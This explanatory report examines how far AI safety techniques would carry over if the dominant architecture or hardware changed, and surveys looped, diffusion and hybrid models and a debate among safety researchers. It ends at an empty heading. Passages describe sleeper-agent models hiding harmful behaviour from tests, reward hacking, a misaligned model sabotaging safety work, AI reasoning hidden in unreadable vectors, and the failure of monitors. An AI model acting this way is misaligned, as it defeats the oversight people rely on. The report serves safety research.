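# How prepared AI safety research is for a change of dominant architecture or hardware

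## What would change in a shift, and what safety research now relies on

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Most people in the field work on large language models built as transformers, which developers train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. The transformer is an architecture, meaning a design for which operations a model performs and how information passes between them. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and it has been dominant since about 2018.

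A shift here means that the leading developers replace the dominant architecture, way of learning or hardware with another. Some safety techniques would transfer, meaning they would keep working with little or no change, and others would stop working. Researchers disagree about how many would transfer. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know roughly what a transformer does and which of its features the techniques rely on.

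### How a transformer produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes the numbers a little. The numbers at any point in the stack are the model's activations. Its weights, or parameters, are set during training and stay the same from one text to the next. For example, Google's DiffusionGemma, a fairly small model with 26 billion parameters, has 30 layers, 2,816 activations per token and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026).

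Each layer does two jobs. One is attention, which moves information between tokens. For every token the layer computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of each token up to that point, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values $v_i$ in those proportions:

$$\text{output}_t=\sum_{i\le t} w_{ti}\,v_i,\qquad w_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

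Here $d$ is the length of the query. This step lets the computation for the word "it" draw on the noun that "it" stands for, even if the noun came pages earlier. The layer also transforms each token's activations separately.

A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. Later passes can look up the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, but each layer reads only the keys and values stored at that same layer. A result computed in the top layers can therefore get back to the bottom layers only as a written token.

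That restriction matters a great deal for safety. Developers now train models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, the chain of thought, goes back in as input like any other. The model can work out an intermediate result, write it down and carry on from there, which gets it past the fixed number of layers. On a long problem some of the reasoning has to pass through text, and people can read text. (Opaque serial depth is a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model can do between two such readable points.)

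Attention needs a lot of computation and memory when texts are long. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length, and the store of keys and values grows in proportion to the length (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*). *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a commentator's essay, puts that store at about 320 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model with a million tokens of text. Much of the search for alternatives aims to reduce these requirements.

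### The alternatives, and how far developers have adopted them

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, replace the growing store with a memory of fixed size. In the basic form the memory $h$ and the output $r$ at token $t$ are

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t,\qquad r_t = C\,h_t$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $A$ governs how much of the old memory persists, $B$ what the layer writes and $C$ what it reads out. In Mamba all three effects depend on the current token, so a model can hold on to a name through a long digression and discard filler. Older recurrent networks also carried a memory from token to token, but they had to work through a training text one token at a time. The simple form of this update lets a GPU combine many steps at once. The price is precision: as Tan and colleagues put it, the model no longer keeps past tokens as separate entries that it can retrieve. Linear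 attention arrives at much the same place from the other side, by simplifying the attention formula until the sum over past tokens fits in a table of fixed size.

Hybrids mix such layers with ordinary attention. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with 2.8 trillion parameters, has three linear-attention layers for each attention layer, and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model uses the same ratio. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrids the attention layers retrieve information, while the linear-attention layers help build the query and so help determine what is retrieved. A researcher who examined only the attention layers, because they are more familiar, would miss how the linear-attention layers influence retrieval.

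Hybrids are now common. Among the publicly documented releases that Tan and colleagues could classify, hybrids made up none of the 6 from 2022–23, 9 of the 25 from 2024–25, and 17 of the 27 from the first nine months of 2026. These figures somewhat overstate the move to recurrence, because the survey also counts as hybrids models that only alternate full attention with attention to nearby tokens. Of the eleven leading open-weight models it lists, five have recurrent layers of some kind, and all eleven can still look up individual past tokens. The movement has not all been in one direction. The Chinese developer MiniMax began with a linear-attention hybrid, went back to full attention, and then moved to a mix of full and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones.

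Diffusion language models change the order in which text is generated. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of up to 256 random tokens and processes the whole block at once. It keeps the predictions it is most confident in, replaces the rest with new random tokens, and repeats until the text is stable. *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) notes that it can also discard a token it had accepted. Its layers are still transformer layers. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026) describes how Google made the model by further training an ordinary one, Gemma 4, on less than a tenth of the tokens used to train the original. DiffusionGemma produces around 20 tokens per forward pass and can still write out its reasoning before it answers.

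Diffusion models are also on sale. Inception reported in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that dozens of enterprises had put its previous diffusion model into production. Its Mercury 3, from October 2026, writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, and Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* compares it with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Those are the fast, cheap models of their families, so diffusion models have not yet matched the most capable models.

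A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times within one forward pass. This adds computation per token without adding weights. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. A 2025 Google paper, summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), found that on many reasoning tasks $k$ layers run $L$ times perform nearly as well as an ordinary model with $k\times L$ layers. A group led from ByteDance pursued the same design in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

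Looping reached commercial models in the autumn of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it. Three developers then announced looped models within a week. SenseTime released the weights and code of Loop-9B on 17 November, according to TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026). Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the other two developers, Thinking Machines Lab and the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token. Z.ai's first looped model, GLM-5.4, has 750 billion parameters and runs a block of its layers twice. Z.ai compares it to models three or four times its size, but Maier (2026) points out in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* that Z.ai published no benchmark scores for it.

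A looped model still has to write a token at the end of each pass. With latent reasoning in continuous vectors, which researchers sometimes call neuralese, the model would instead feed its final activations straight back in as the next input. This could carry much more information from one step to the next. One token from a vocabulary of 262,144 carries at most 18 bits, whereas 2,816 activations at 16 bits each can hold about 45,000 bits, though a model would surely use only a fraction of that. The drawback is that nobody can read the vectors.

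Continual learning is a different sort of change. A state-space model's memory changes with every token, but the weights that control it stay fixed, and the memory starts empty with each new text. A model that learned continually would change its weights, or some other memory not made of text, while in use. If one copy spent a month in a bank and another spent it in a hospital, they would no longer be quite the same model. Titans, a research design that uses a small neural network as its long-term memory, is a partial step towards this.

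These changes are not yet a shift, because developers are altering the transformer piece by piece and the best open-weight models all still use attention in some form. Much less is public about the closed models from the leading American companies, which is why Astra's design became the subject of press reports.

### Four kinds of shift

Which safety techniques a shift threatens depends largely on what it changes. The mildest case is a change of component, in which developers swap one operation inside the model for another, as in the hybrids. The model still takes in and produces text, writes out its long reasoning, keeps its weights fixed after release, and runs on the same chips.

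A change of channel moves the model's reasoning out of readable text. Latent reasoning in vectors is the clear example. Diffusion is a partial example because the model still writes in words but can revise a whole block as it goes, so the finished text may not show the order in which it reached its conclusions. Looping is hard to classify because it depends on the number of passes. Running some layers two or three times amounts to a somewhat deeper transformer, which is a change of component. But a model that looped a hundred times before each word might do internally the reasoning that now takes a page of text.

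Developers now train a model, test it, and release the version they tested. With continual learning, the model would keep learning after release, so it could come to differ from that version.

The last kind of shift is a change of chip. New hardware could in principle run exactly the same model, so nothing that depends on the model's internal workings would be affected. In practice, chips and architectures tend to change together. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* argues that the transformer became dominant because it ran well in parallel on GPUs, and that any successor has to do the same. If so, a chip with different strengths could lead to a different architecture.

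### What the main safety techniques rely on

Safety techniques fall into five broad families. The table lists the property of current systems that each family relies on, and the kinds of shift that would weaken or remove that property.

| Family | What people do | Property of current systems it relies on | Shifts that threaten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internals-based methods | Read or alter activations to detect or change what the model is doing | A known layout of layers, each run once per token, and weights that stay fixed | Component, channel, way of learning |
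| Reading the chain of thought | Check the model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent | Long reasoning has to pass through text that reflects it | Channel |
| Behavioural tests | Give the model tasks and record what it does | The model in use is the one that was tested, and behaves as it did then | Way of learning |
| Alignment training | Reward outputs that people or other models judge good | Graders can judge the outputs, and the effect lasts after release | Way of learning, and channel in part |
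| Compute-based rules | Apply duties above a set amount of training computation, or control chips | Capability roughly follows computation, which happens in large runs on countable chips | Chip, way of learning |

Internals-based methods depend on more details of the model than other methods do. They include probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept such as malicious intent in the activations, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, acknowledges that researchers developed these tools mostly on transformers that generate text one token at a time.

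Steering vectors, which push a model towards some behaviour, show how safety methods come to depend on architecture. To make a model hold to its medical advice when a patient objects, researchers run pairs of contrasting inputs through it, one firm and one obliging. They record the activations at a chosen layer for the last token, average the differences, and add the result at that layer each time the model produces a token. Each step is well defined in an ordinary transformer. In GLM-5.4 some layers run twice, so the researcher has to decide which pass to record and which to alter. DiffusionGemma works on up to 256 positions at once, so the last token is no longer an obvious place to record activations. Barez and colleagues also note that many studies measure behaviour by the predicted next token, such as "yes" or "no" to a harmful request, and a diffusion model has no single next token.

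Smaller architectural changes have already complicated safety research. Many current transformers use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If a researcher alters the activations at one such layer, the routers in later layers may pick different experts, making it hard to tell whether the alteration itself or the new selection changed the output.

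Reading the chain of thought requires much less knowledge of a model's internals, and a new component can leave it unaffected. It works only if hard reasoning has to pass through text and the text accurately reflects that reasoning. Architecture mainly affects the first condition. Training can undermine the second even in an ordinary transformer, so safety researchers could lose the technique without any shift in architecture or hardware. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it "fragile" and said that it was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Astra*).

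Behavioural tests look like the safest of the five, since a tester only needs to give the model inputs and watch what it does. But they can miss a model that behaves well under test and badly elsewhere. Barez and colleagues cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide a harmful behaviour. Standard tests missed the behaviour, but the models' activations revealed it. A shift that disabled the internals-based methods would leave the tests working as before but remove one of the few checks on them.

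Alignment training adjusts a model's weights towards outputs that graders prefer. It doesn't require attention, or even a transformer, but it does require outputs that graders can understand and weights that don't change after training. Compute-based rules hardly depend on the model's design. They rely on facts about the industry, namely that training a powerful model takes an enormous amount of computation and that only a limited number of identifiable chips can supply it.

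### What it would mean to be prepared

In the rest of this report, preparedness means knowing these dependencies, having tested substitutes for the techniques that would fail, and having time to act before the new systems are widely used.

Some safety tools fail without any visible sign. Barez and colleagues observe that a steering vector can stop working without raising an error, and a monitor built on activations can likewise miss what it was meant to catch. A laboratory that carried its old tools over to a new architecture might see nothing wrong, so somebody has to test the tools on that architecture, using cases where the right answer is known.

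Researchers may also have little time to prepare. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has no loops, in August 2026 and its looped successor in November. Google turned an existing model into a diffusion model with a small fraction of the original training, so a developer can switch without starting from scratch. But some of the new designs are available for study before any of them has become dominant. SenseNova, SenseTime's model group, offers Loop-9B under a permissive licence, so anyone with a few GPUs can already test which tools still work on a looped model.

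## The view that most safety research will carry over

Many people expect the first AI able to seize power from humans to be quite different from today's language models. In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, the safety researcher Tim Hua concluded that alignment research on language models would still reduce the risk in that case. Hua was surprised by how much of the research looked reusable.

The case for this view is that safety research can transfer directly or indirectly. In direct transfer, researchers use the same methods, or repeat the same experiments, on the new system. In indirect transfer, the research makes today's models more trustworthy, and those models help people build and oversee the new system.

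Hua defines a language model by its training process, in which developers make many small adjustments to the weights, first by training on a huge body of data and then through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A Mamba or diffusion model trained this way is still a language model, and safety research should transfer to it relatively easily. Hua considers stranger systems, including some that would gain most of their abilities by updating a memory bank, or learn to pursue goals before they knew much about the world. Others would be built by AIs that taught a model law, for example, by editing its weights instead of training it on law books. Hua assumes that people can train the new system to do specific things, and that it is at least as capable as current models but not wildly superhuman.

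### Repeating the research on a new system

Behavioural tests are the simplest to reuse, because existing tests for dangerous capabilities or scheming could run unchanged. Much of the software around them could too, including Petri, which uses AI agents to probe another model for bad behaviour.

Model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, would need retraining, but researchers could use the same procedure. Hua worked on one that writes type hints (notes in code about what kind of data a function takes) during evaluation and omits them in deployment. A researcher could try to train the same habit into a new kind of system and then see which methods detect it. Hua also cites experiments in which researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal and challenged teams to find it, or let a model cheat on badly graded tasks to see whether it then misbehaved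 more widely. Some of those tasks might be reusable unchanged, and AI coding assistants could do much of the work of rerunning the experiments.

One commenter on the post went further, arguing that many alignment methods assume only that the system learns. Much research on AI control, which aims to keep even an untrustworthy AI from doing damage, assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer.

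Methods that rely on a model's internals look less likely to carry over, but Hua expects sparse decomposition, the approach behind sparse autoencoders, to remain useful. A general-purpose AI needs only a little of its knowledge for any one task, so few of its components should be active at once, and a few components are easier to follow than thousands. If different systems also learn similar concepts, researchers could translate an unfamiliar component into one they know from language models. Fixes to the method could carry over as well, such as JumpReLU, a modification that reduces how much some sparse autoencoders underestimate the strength of a feature's activation. Hua is less confident about steering vectors and sees no principled reason why they should transfer.

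Hua concedes that the clearest exception is research on the chain of thought, which needs a system that reasons in text. Some techniques, such as rerunning a model's reasoning from a chosen point to see which steps affect the outcome, might still have counterparts in systems that don't.

Hua worries more that a repeated experiment could run well and still mislead. A personality test that reliably detects sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in language models might not predict how another system behaves. A flaw that researchers train into a new system might also differ from the flaws it would develop naturally. Hua mainly hopes that systems trained on the same world will have similar concepts and generalise in similar ways.

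### The natural representation hypothesis

That hope is the natural representation hypothesis. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) set out an older version. To predict how a car will affect the traffic around it, one needs its position and speed but not the arrangement of its molecules. Wentworth conjectured that most of the world can be summarised like this, and that a wide range of learning systems will therefore arrive at roughly the concepts people use. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI models are already converging in this way, with vision models and language models agreeing more about which things are alike as they get larger.

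*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for translating a language model's activations into ordinary words. Before it was published, Hua suggested that similar translators might work on other kinds of system. If so, they could partly make up for the loss of a readable chain of thought.

There is good evidence that language models share concepts. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one model's embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to summarise texts) into another's without any examples of the same text in both. However, the two model families they show, based on T5 and BERT, are both transformers.

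In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang, Ge and colleagues compared a small transformer with a small Mamba model trained on the same data. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from both, then ran a million tokens through the models to find, for each transformer feature, the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it best. The average correlation was 0.74. Two transformers that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data scored 0.76, so changing the architecture lowered the correlation very little. Mamba's score is probably a bit high because it has twice as many layers, which gave each transformer feature twice as many possible matches. The near-perfect matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features matched less well, and these surely include deception, which safety researchers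 most want to detect.

A newer study by Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, found that 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned with a transformer's, but this result deserves little weight. They counted two features as aligned if both were active on more than 35% of the tokens where either was active, and even the best-matched pair reached only 41%. They chose the threshold after seeing the results and did not measure how much overlap would occur by chance.

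Evidence for broader convergence, including between images and text, depends heavily on how researchers measure it. A common method takes $n$ items, such as captioned pictures, and finds each item's $k$ nearest neighbours according to each model. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours for item $i$, the score is the average share they have in common:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

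Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, compared an image model with a language model on 1,024 items. On average, the models shared 1.35 of an item's ten nearest neighbours (a score of 0.135), where unrelated models would share about 0.1. When the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Both models distinguished cars from cats, but among thousands of cars one might group them by pose and the other by make. Scores for pairs of models that handled the same kind of data stayed stable under the same test. This is more encouraging for safety research, because a successor to today's language models would probably also learn largely from text.

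Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that measures comparing the whole pattern of similarities among items give higher scores to larger models, even when the models have nothing in common. Wider models use more numbers to represent each item, so there are more chance resemblances. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best pair. When Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance score by shuffling the items and corrected for it, the apparent convergence in the overall pattern largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained.

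Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the trend can vanish because of how that correction accounts for choosing the best pair of layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still tended to agree more with vision models. They conclude that convergence of the overall pattern "remains open".

It also matters for safety whether models use shared concepts in the same way. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave reasoning problems to 16 language models, all transformers. Similarity between models averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers, up to the point where a probe could begin to predict whether the answer would be right, and only 0.274 in the later ones. They took this to mean that the models represent the input similarly but reason about it differently. But untrained networks scored 0.864 on the same measure,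 against 0.612 for trained ones overall, so a high score is poor evidence that models have learned the same thing. The low score may also be partly an artefact. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, likewise found that untrained networks scored higher than trained ones, and attributed this to a few unusually large activations.

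Cárdenas Piepereit also ran a more direct test, training a small network to translate one model's activations into another's. For three pairs of ordinary transformers, the network picked the right question from 20 candidates 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With a fourth model, which reads text in both directions, it did no better than guessing. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated activations into the receiving model while it wrote an answer. The answer moved detectably towards the original question in only one of the three pairs, and in only 7 of 30 trials for that pair. The experiment was small, and a better translator might do more, but similar activations didn't guarantee similar effects.

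Differences between models can matter more to an overseer than what they share. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a form of sparse decomposition that separates the features two models share from those only one has. The method found a feature in Qwen, a Chinese model, that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and one in Llama, an American model, for American exceptionalism. This result supports Hua's suggestion that sparse decomposition could help researchers compare systems. It also means that two ordinary transformers can differ in the sort of feature an auditor would look for.

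The evidence so far favours a modest version of the hypothesis, in which models trained on similar text share many concepts, especially simple ones, even when their architectures differ. None of these experiments involved a system as unusual as those on Hua's list. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares this convergence to that of sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar shapes because they face similar pressures. On this view, convergence can be real and useful but still break down when the architecture or training changes.

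### Why there may be no clean break

More safety research would carry over if old components stayed in use alongside new ones. When Mamba, a state-space model, was new, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that developers would combine state-space models, which are good at long-term memory, with transformers, which are good at using the details of their current input. The writer guessed that an AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work might need only about five kinds of neural-network block, a few dozen conventional algorithms to coordinate them, and a dozen or so tools such as physics simulators and theorem provers. Companies would have invested so much in running, interpreting and monitoring the familiar blocks that they would keep them even if more efficient ones appeared.

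The prediction about hybrids has held up well in the recent releases that Tan and colleagues surveyed. But gradual change can still end in replacement. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, so developers can add new kinds of layer and later remove old ones. A safety tool could stop working during this process even if no one had announced a new architecture. The forum writer also warned that understanding each component would not show that the whole system was safe.

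Developers can also carry over what an old model has learned. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) found that a diffusion language model can inherit the representations of an ordinary one with a fraction of the usual training. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer, with Dream-7B, a diffusion model built from Qwen2.5, and LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch. Dream's activations changed from layer to layer much as Qwen's did, whereas LLaDA's hardly changed through the first 13 layers or so. LLaDA could skip six layers and keep 94% of its score on school mathematics problems, while Qwen kept only 42% after skipping four.

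Safety tools may therefore be more likely to work on a converted model than on one trained from scratch, even if both generate text in the same way. DiffusionGemma is a converted model, so it would be among the more favourable cases. However, the contrast rests on only one from-scratch model, LLaDA, because Goel and colleagues could find no others of its size.

### Using today's models to build and watch the next ones

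The indirect route works even if the new system doesn't resemble a language model. If language models do much of the work of building their successors, a badly misaligned one could sabotage safety work or give the successor goals of its own. Hua doesn't think people would be doomed in that situation, but thinks they would be much better off with models they could trust. The models would also have to try their best on work that is hard to check, and not claim too early to have aligned the successor. Trusted language models could then monitor the new system's behaviour, even if nobody understood its internals.

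Hua concedes that better-aligned models may also be more useful for building powerful new systems, and so might bring the danger closer. Hua sees this as the familiar objection that alignment research speeds up AI progress, not a new problem created by a shift. That seems right, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Hua also leaves open whether more people should work on language models, since that depends on what else they could be doing.

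Some researchers expect AIs to take over safety research before any new paradigm arrives. Current methods would then have to work only until AIs could outperform people at all intellectual work, including alignment, and the AIs would deal with the next paradigm. In one online exchange, a defender of this idea argued that people could use other evidence to decide whether the AIs' judgement was good enough, without checking whether their alignment research would apply to future systems. The defender guessed that careful work with current methods might reduce the risk from handing over to a superintelligence to about 25%, and perhaps much lower.

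The critic in that exchange replied that AIs might produce work that looks fine on a quick review but is wrong. Before handing the research over to AIs, people would need a way to catch such work and would need to know that the AIs' more powerful successors would stay aligned. The critic sees these as the central problems of aligning a superintelligence, and concludes that people would have to solve them before a handover could be safe. The disagreement is largely about whether people can judge a researcher's trustworthiness without being able to judge the research.

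Hua assumes that the new system is not wildly superhuman, which leaves out the hardest part of this dispute. Hua defends this limit by arguing that aligning systems near human level is a useful step towards aligning stronger ones, but accepts that moving from an early superintelligence to a wildly superhuman one would be a further change, and that today's methods might again fail to carry over.

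## The view that research tied to current models will be lost

The critic in that exchange was John Wentworth, who also set out the natural abstraction hypothesis. He thinks it is obvious that paradigm shifts will invalidate much of today's alignment research before anyone builds a superintelligence. In this debate, a paradigm includes the architecture, how developers train systems, and what people use them for.

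A mild version of this worry is common. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) warns that a new architecture might force alignment researchers to start almost from scratch. Wentworth goes further and thinks most work on today's models will predictably come to nothing. The computer scientist Jon Gauthier and Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain algorithms, reached related conclusions through different reasoning.

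### Subproblems and the central problem

*So you want to make marginal progress* (Wentworth, 2025) makes the argument with a parable. Some friends are planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles before online maps existed. Alice works on the main problem of which road to take for most of the way. One friend plans a route between two towns near the coast, and another finds a petrol station there. Alice then chooses Interstate 5, which runs inland, so both have wasted their time. Two other friends do work that helps whatever the route. One buys snacks, and the other notices that only a couple of easy passes cross the mountains north of Los Angeles and works out how to reach the hotel from each.

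Applied to AI safety, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Alignment has a hard central problem that nobody has solved.
2. Solving it will change what the remaining problems look like.
3. Work on a smaller problem will therefore be useful only if it fits many possible solutions to the central one.
4. Most current work fits only current models.
5. So most current work will probably be worthless, and not just slightly useful.

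The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Ryan Greenblatt replied to Wentworth that many fields have no such bottleneck. Medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess mostly advance through small improvements that combine easily. AI also advances this way, since better training data helps whatever the optimiser, and a new design like Mamba can reuse most of the parts of older ones. Wentworth answered that these fields have already solved their central problems, so only small ones remain.

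A mechanical engineer in the discussion described robotics in a way that fits both accounts. One or two big obstacles tend to hold the field back at any given time. Ten or fifteen years ago they may have been motors and processor delays, and now they are machine vision and batteries. Once a component is good enough, work on it turns into minor refinement. On this account, Greenblatt and Wentworth disagree about what stage alignment has reached. The first premise would look much weaker if separately developed safety techniques kept adding up across model generations without anyone having to redo them.

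The third premise is also too strong in some cases. One commenter noted that a friend who was 65% sure of the main road could sensibly plan around it. Wentworth agreed, but said that the hard case is when nobody knows the options. Another commenter pointed out that nobody in the parable has the job of giving the others more time. A safety measure that works only on current models could still prevent a disaster while others work on the central problem.

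The argument also depends on when the shift comes. Another forum writer guessed that human-level AI, if it arrives before 2035, has about a 65% chance of coming from scaled-up language models, but put the chance for superintelligence at perhaps 30%. If those guesses are right, research tied to language models would probably matter for the first systems able to automate AI research, but probably not for much stronger ones.

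In an essay from early 2022, Wentworth guessed that the next paradigm was less than five years away. Nearly five years later, the best open-weight models are still language models that use attention. But training language models to reason at length has changed them a great deal, and Wentworth had allowed for large changes within language models too.

### The paradigmatic gap

In 2018, after a workshop on AI safety, Gauthier wrote about research on controlling systems somewhat more powerful than those of the time. Many of the researchers assumed that their solutions would also help with superintelligence. Gauthier thought they had overlooked what he called a paradigmatic gap, in which a change in technology makes the solutions irrelevant.

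Gauthier's example was New York in the 1890s, which had more than 100,000 horses. Their manure dried into dust, washed into ground-floor homes and attracted flies that spread typhoid. The city could limit the number of horses, which would have stalled its growth, or get better at cleaning up after them. He says he would have voted for cleaning up. Then trolleys and cars replaced the horses, and the problem disappeared. But cars brought exhaust fumes and made drunk drivers far more dangerous, problems he thinks nobody working on horses could have foreseen.

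A change of architecture or hardware can make research lose its value in two ways. The problem it addresses may disappear, as horse manure in the streets did when cars replaced horses. Or the problem may remain but need a different solution. Cars run people over, as runaway horses did, but airbags and traffic lights are nothing like the measures people used against the horses.

Gauthier listed assumptions of machine learning that he expected mostly to be obsolete within decades. They included training a system before releasing it, learning by small adjustments to parameters, and giving an agent a fixed menu of actions. He thought the problem of specifying rewards for powerful systems would matter only if at least four items on the list held. Suppose, for illustration, that each had an independent 80% chance of lasting. The chance that all four would last is then

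$$0.8^4\approx 0.41$$

so a researcher should discount the work by more than half, even though each assumption looks fairly safe. Gauthier offered no such numbers and said he found the probability of a shift hard to estimate. He asked only that people take it into account when they decide what to work on, and that they prefer solutions that would work whether or not a given assumption survived.

Two of the assumptions on his list, training before release and learning by small adjustments, have held up so far. If people in the 1890s could not have foreseen the dangers of cars, then by the same analogy AI researchers may be unable to prepare for the next paradigm, and their best option may be to deal with the problems caused by the current one. Byrnes avoids this difficulty because he thinks he knows roughly what the next paradigm will be.

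### Why language models may be unusually easy to align

Byrnes expects the decisive shift to be to "brain-like AGI", AI that uses the same algorithmic tricks that let people invent science and run companies. It would learn mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. He thinks it would have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board and video games this way, than with a language model.

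In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that language models are fairly well behaved because they learn by imitation. During pretraining, a model that sees a person write a word in some context becomes more likely to write that word itself. Human habits and values come along with the words. Byrnes gives a partly made-up example of a model that has to write a difficult proof. With random weights its chance of success might be $10^{-50}$. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on human or AI feedback to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30%. One can measure what each stage contributes in bits:

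$$\text{bits}=\log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

On these numbers pretraining contributes about 156 bits, and everything after it about 8.

A brain-like system would also learn from watching people, but it would learn only facts. Byrnes asks readers to imagine someone with no social instincts who sees a man queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that queuing gets you ice cream, but feels no urge to respect the queue. Byrnes thinks that such an AI would, by default, be nice to people only while doing so was useful to it.

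This is why he doubts that training on human feedback would transfer. Developers commonly train a language model $\pi$ to maximise something like

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the grader's score for an output $y$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from its pretrained version $\pi_0$. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. The penalty helps because the pretrained model already writes sensible text. A brain-like system would start from random weights, and keeping it close to those would leave it unable to do anything useful. Without the penalty, a capable system would look for ways to satisfy the grader that nobody intended. The score also can't distinguish a system that avoids bad behaviour from one that avoids getting caught.

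Greenblatt replied that interpretability, AI control and training on human feedback could all transfer straightforwardly. He also expects any move towards something like MuZero to be gradual, probably with language models as components. If so, the new system would retain some of what its language model had learned by imitation, and Byrnes's main reason for pessimism would be much weaker. It would also be weaker if an agent trained from scratch, with no human text, stayed honest when lying would earn it more reward.

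### What Byrnes expects to survive

Byrnes expects several other safety measures to fail. A brain-like system would keep learning in use, so it might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. Using a weaker, trusted AI to check a stronger one would be difficult for the same reason. If the stronger AI had spent six months planning a company, the weaker one could not judge even 0.1% of the plan's decisions without learning most of what the stronger one had learned.

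Rules based on computing power would also do little. Byrnes guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that one gaming GPU could be enough to train a human-level system, which would put superintelligence within reach of tens of thousands of groups. He also guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and at most two years. Preparation would therefore have to start while the new approach still looked irrelevant.

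Most of the work Byrnes expects to matter again is older. Before ChatGPT, safety researchers collected cases of AIs exploiting badly written reward functions, such as a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Many people now treat this worry as almost a joke, because language models usually understand what a request means. Byrnes thinks it will return with systems that learn their goals from a reward function written in code. He expects language models to remain useful as research tools, much as search engines are, and he supports planning for the possibility that he is wrong about their limits.

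The premise about those limits is the easiest to check, and Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the answer would come "quite soon". One part of it, his argument that learning from human text has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge, already looks weak because AI systems built on language models have since proved mathematical results that no person had proved. A more defensible version of the view compares language models to chess engines, which keep improving but will never take over the world because they lack other important abilities. A language model would largely refute the premise if it passed Byrnes's test, which is to found a company and bring it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help.

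However, it might not save the safety research. Byrnes expects that language models could get that far only through much more reinforcement learning and some form of continual learning. Imitation would then explain less of their behaviour, and they would behave well less reliably. On this argument, developers could lose what makes current models tractable even if they keep the transformer.

### Research that assumes no architecture

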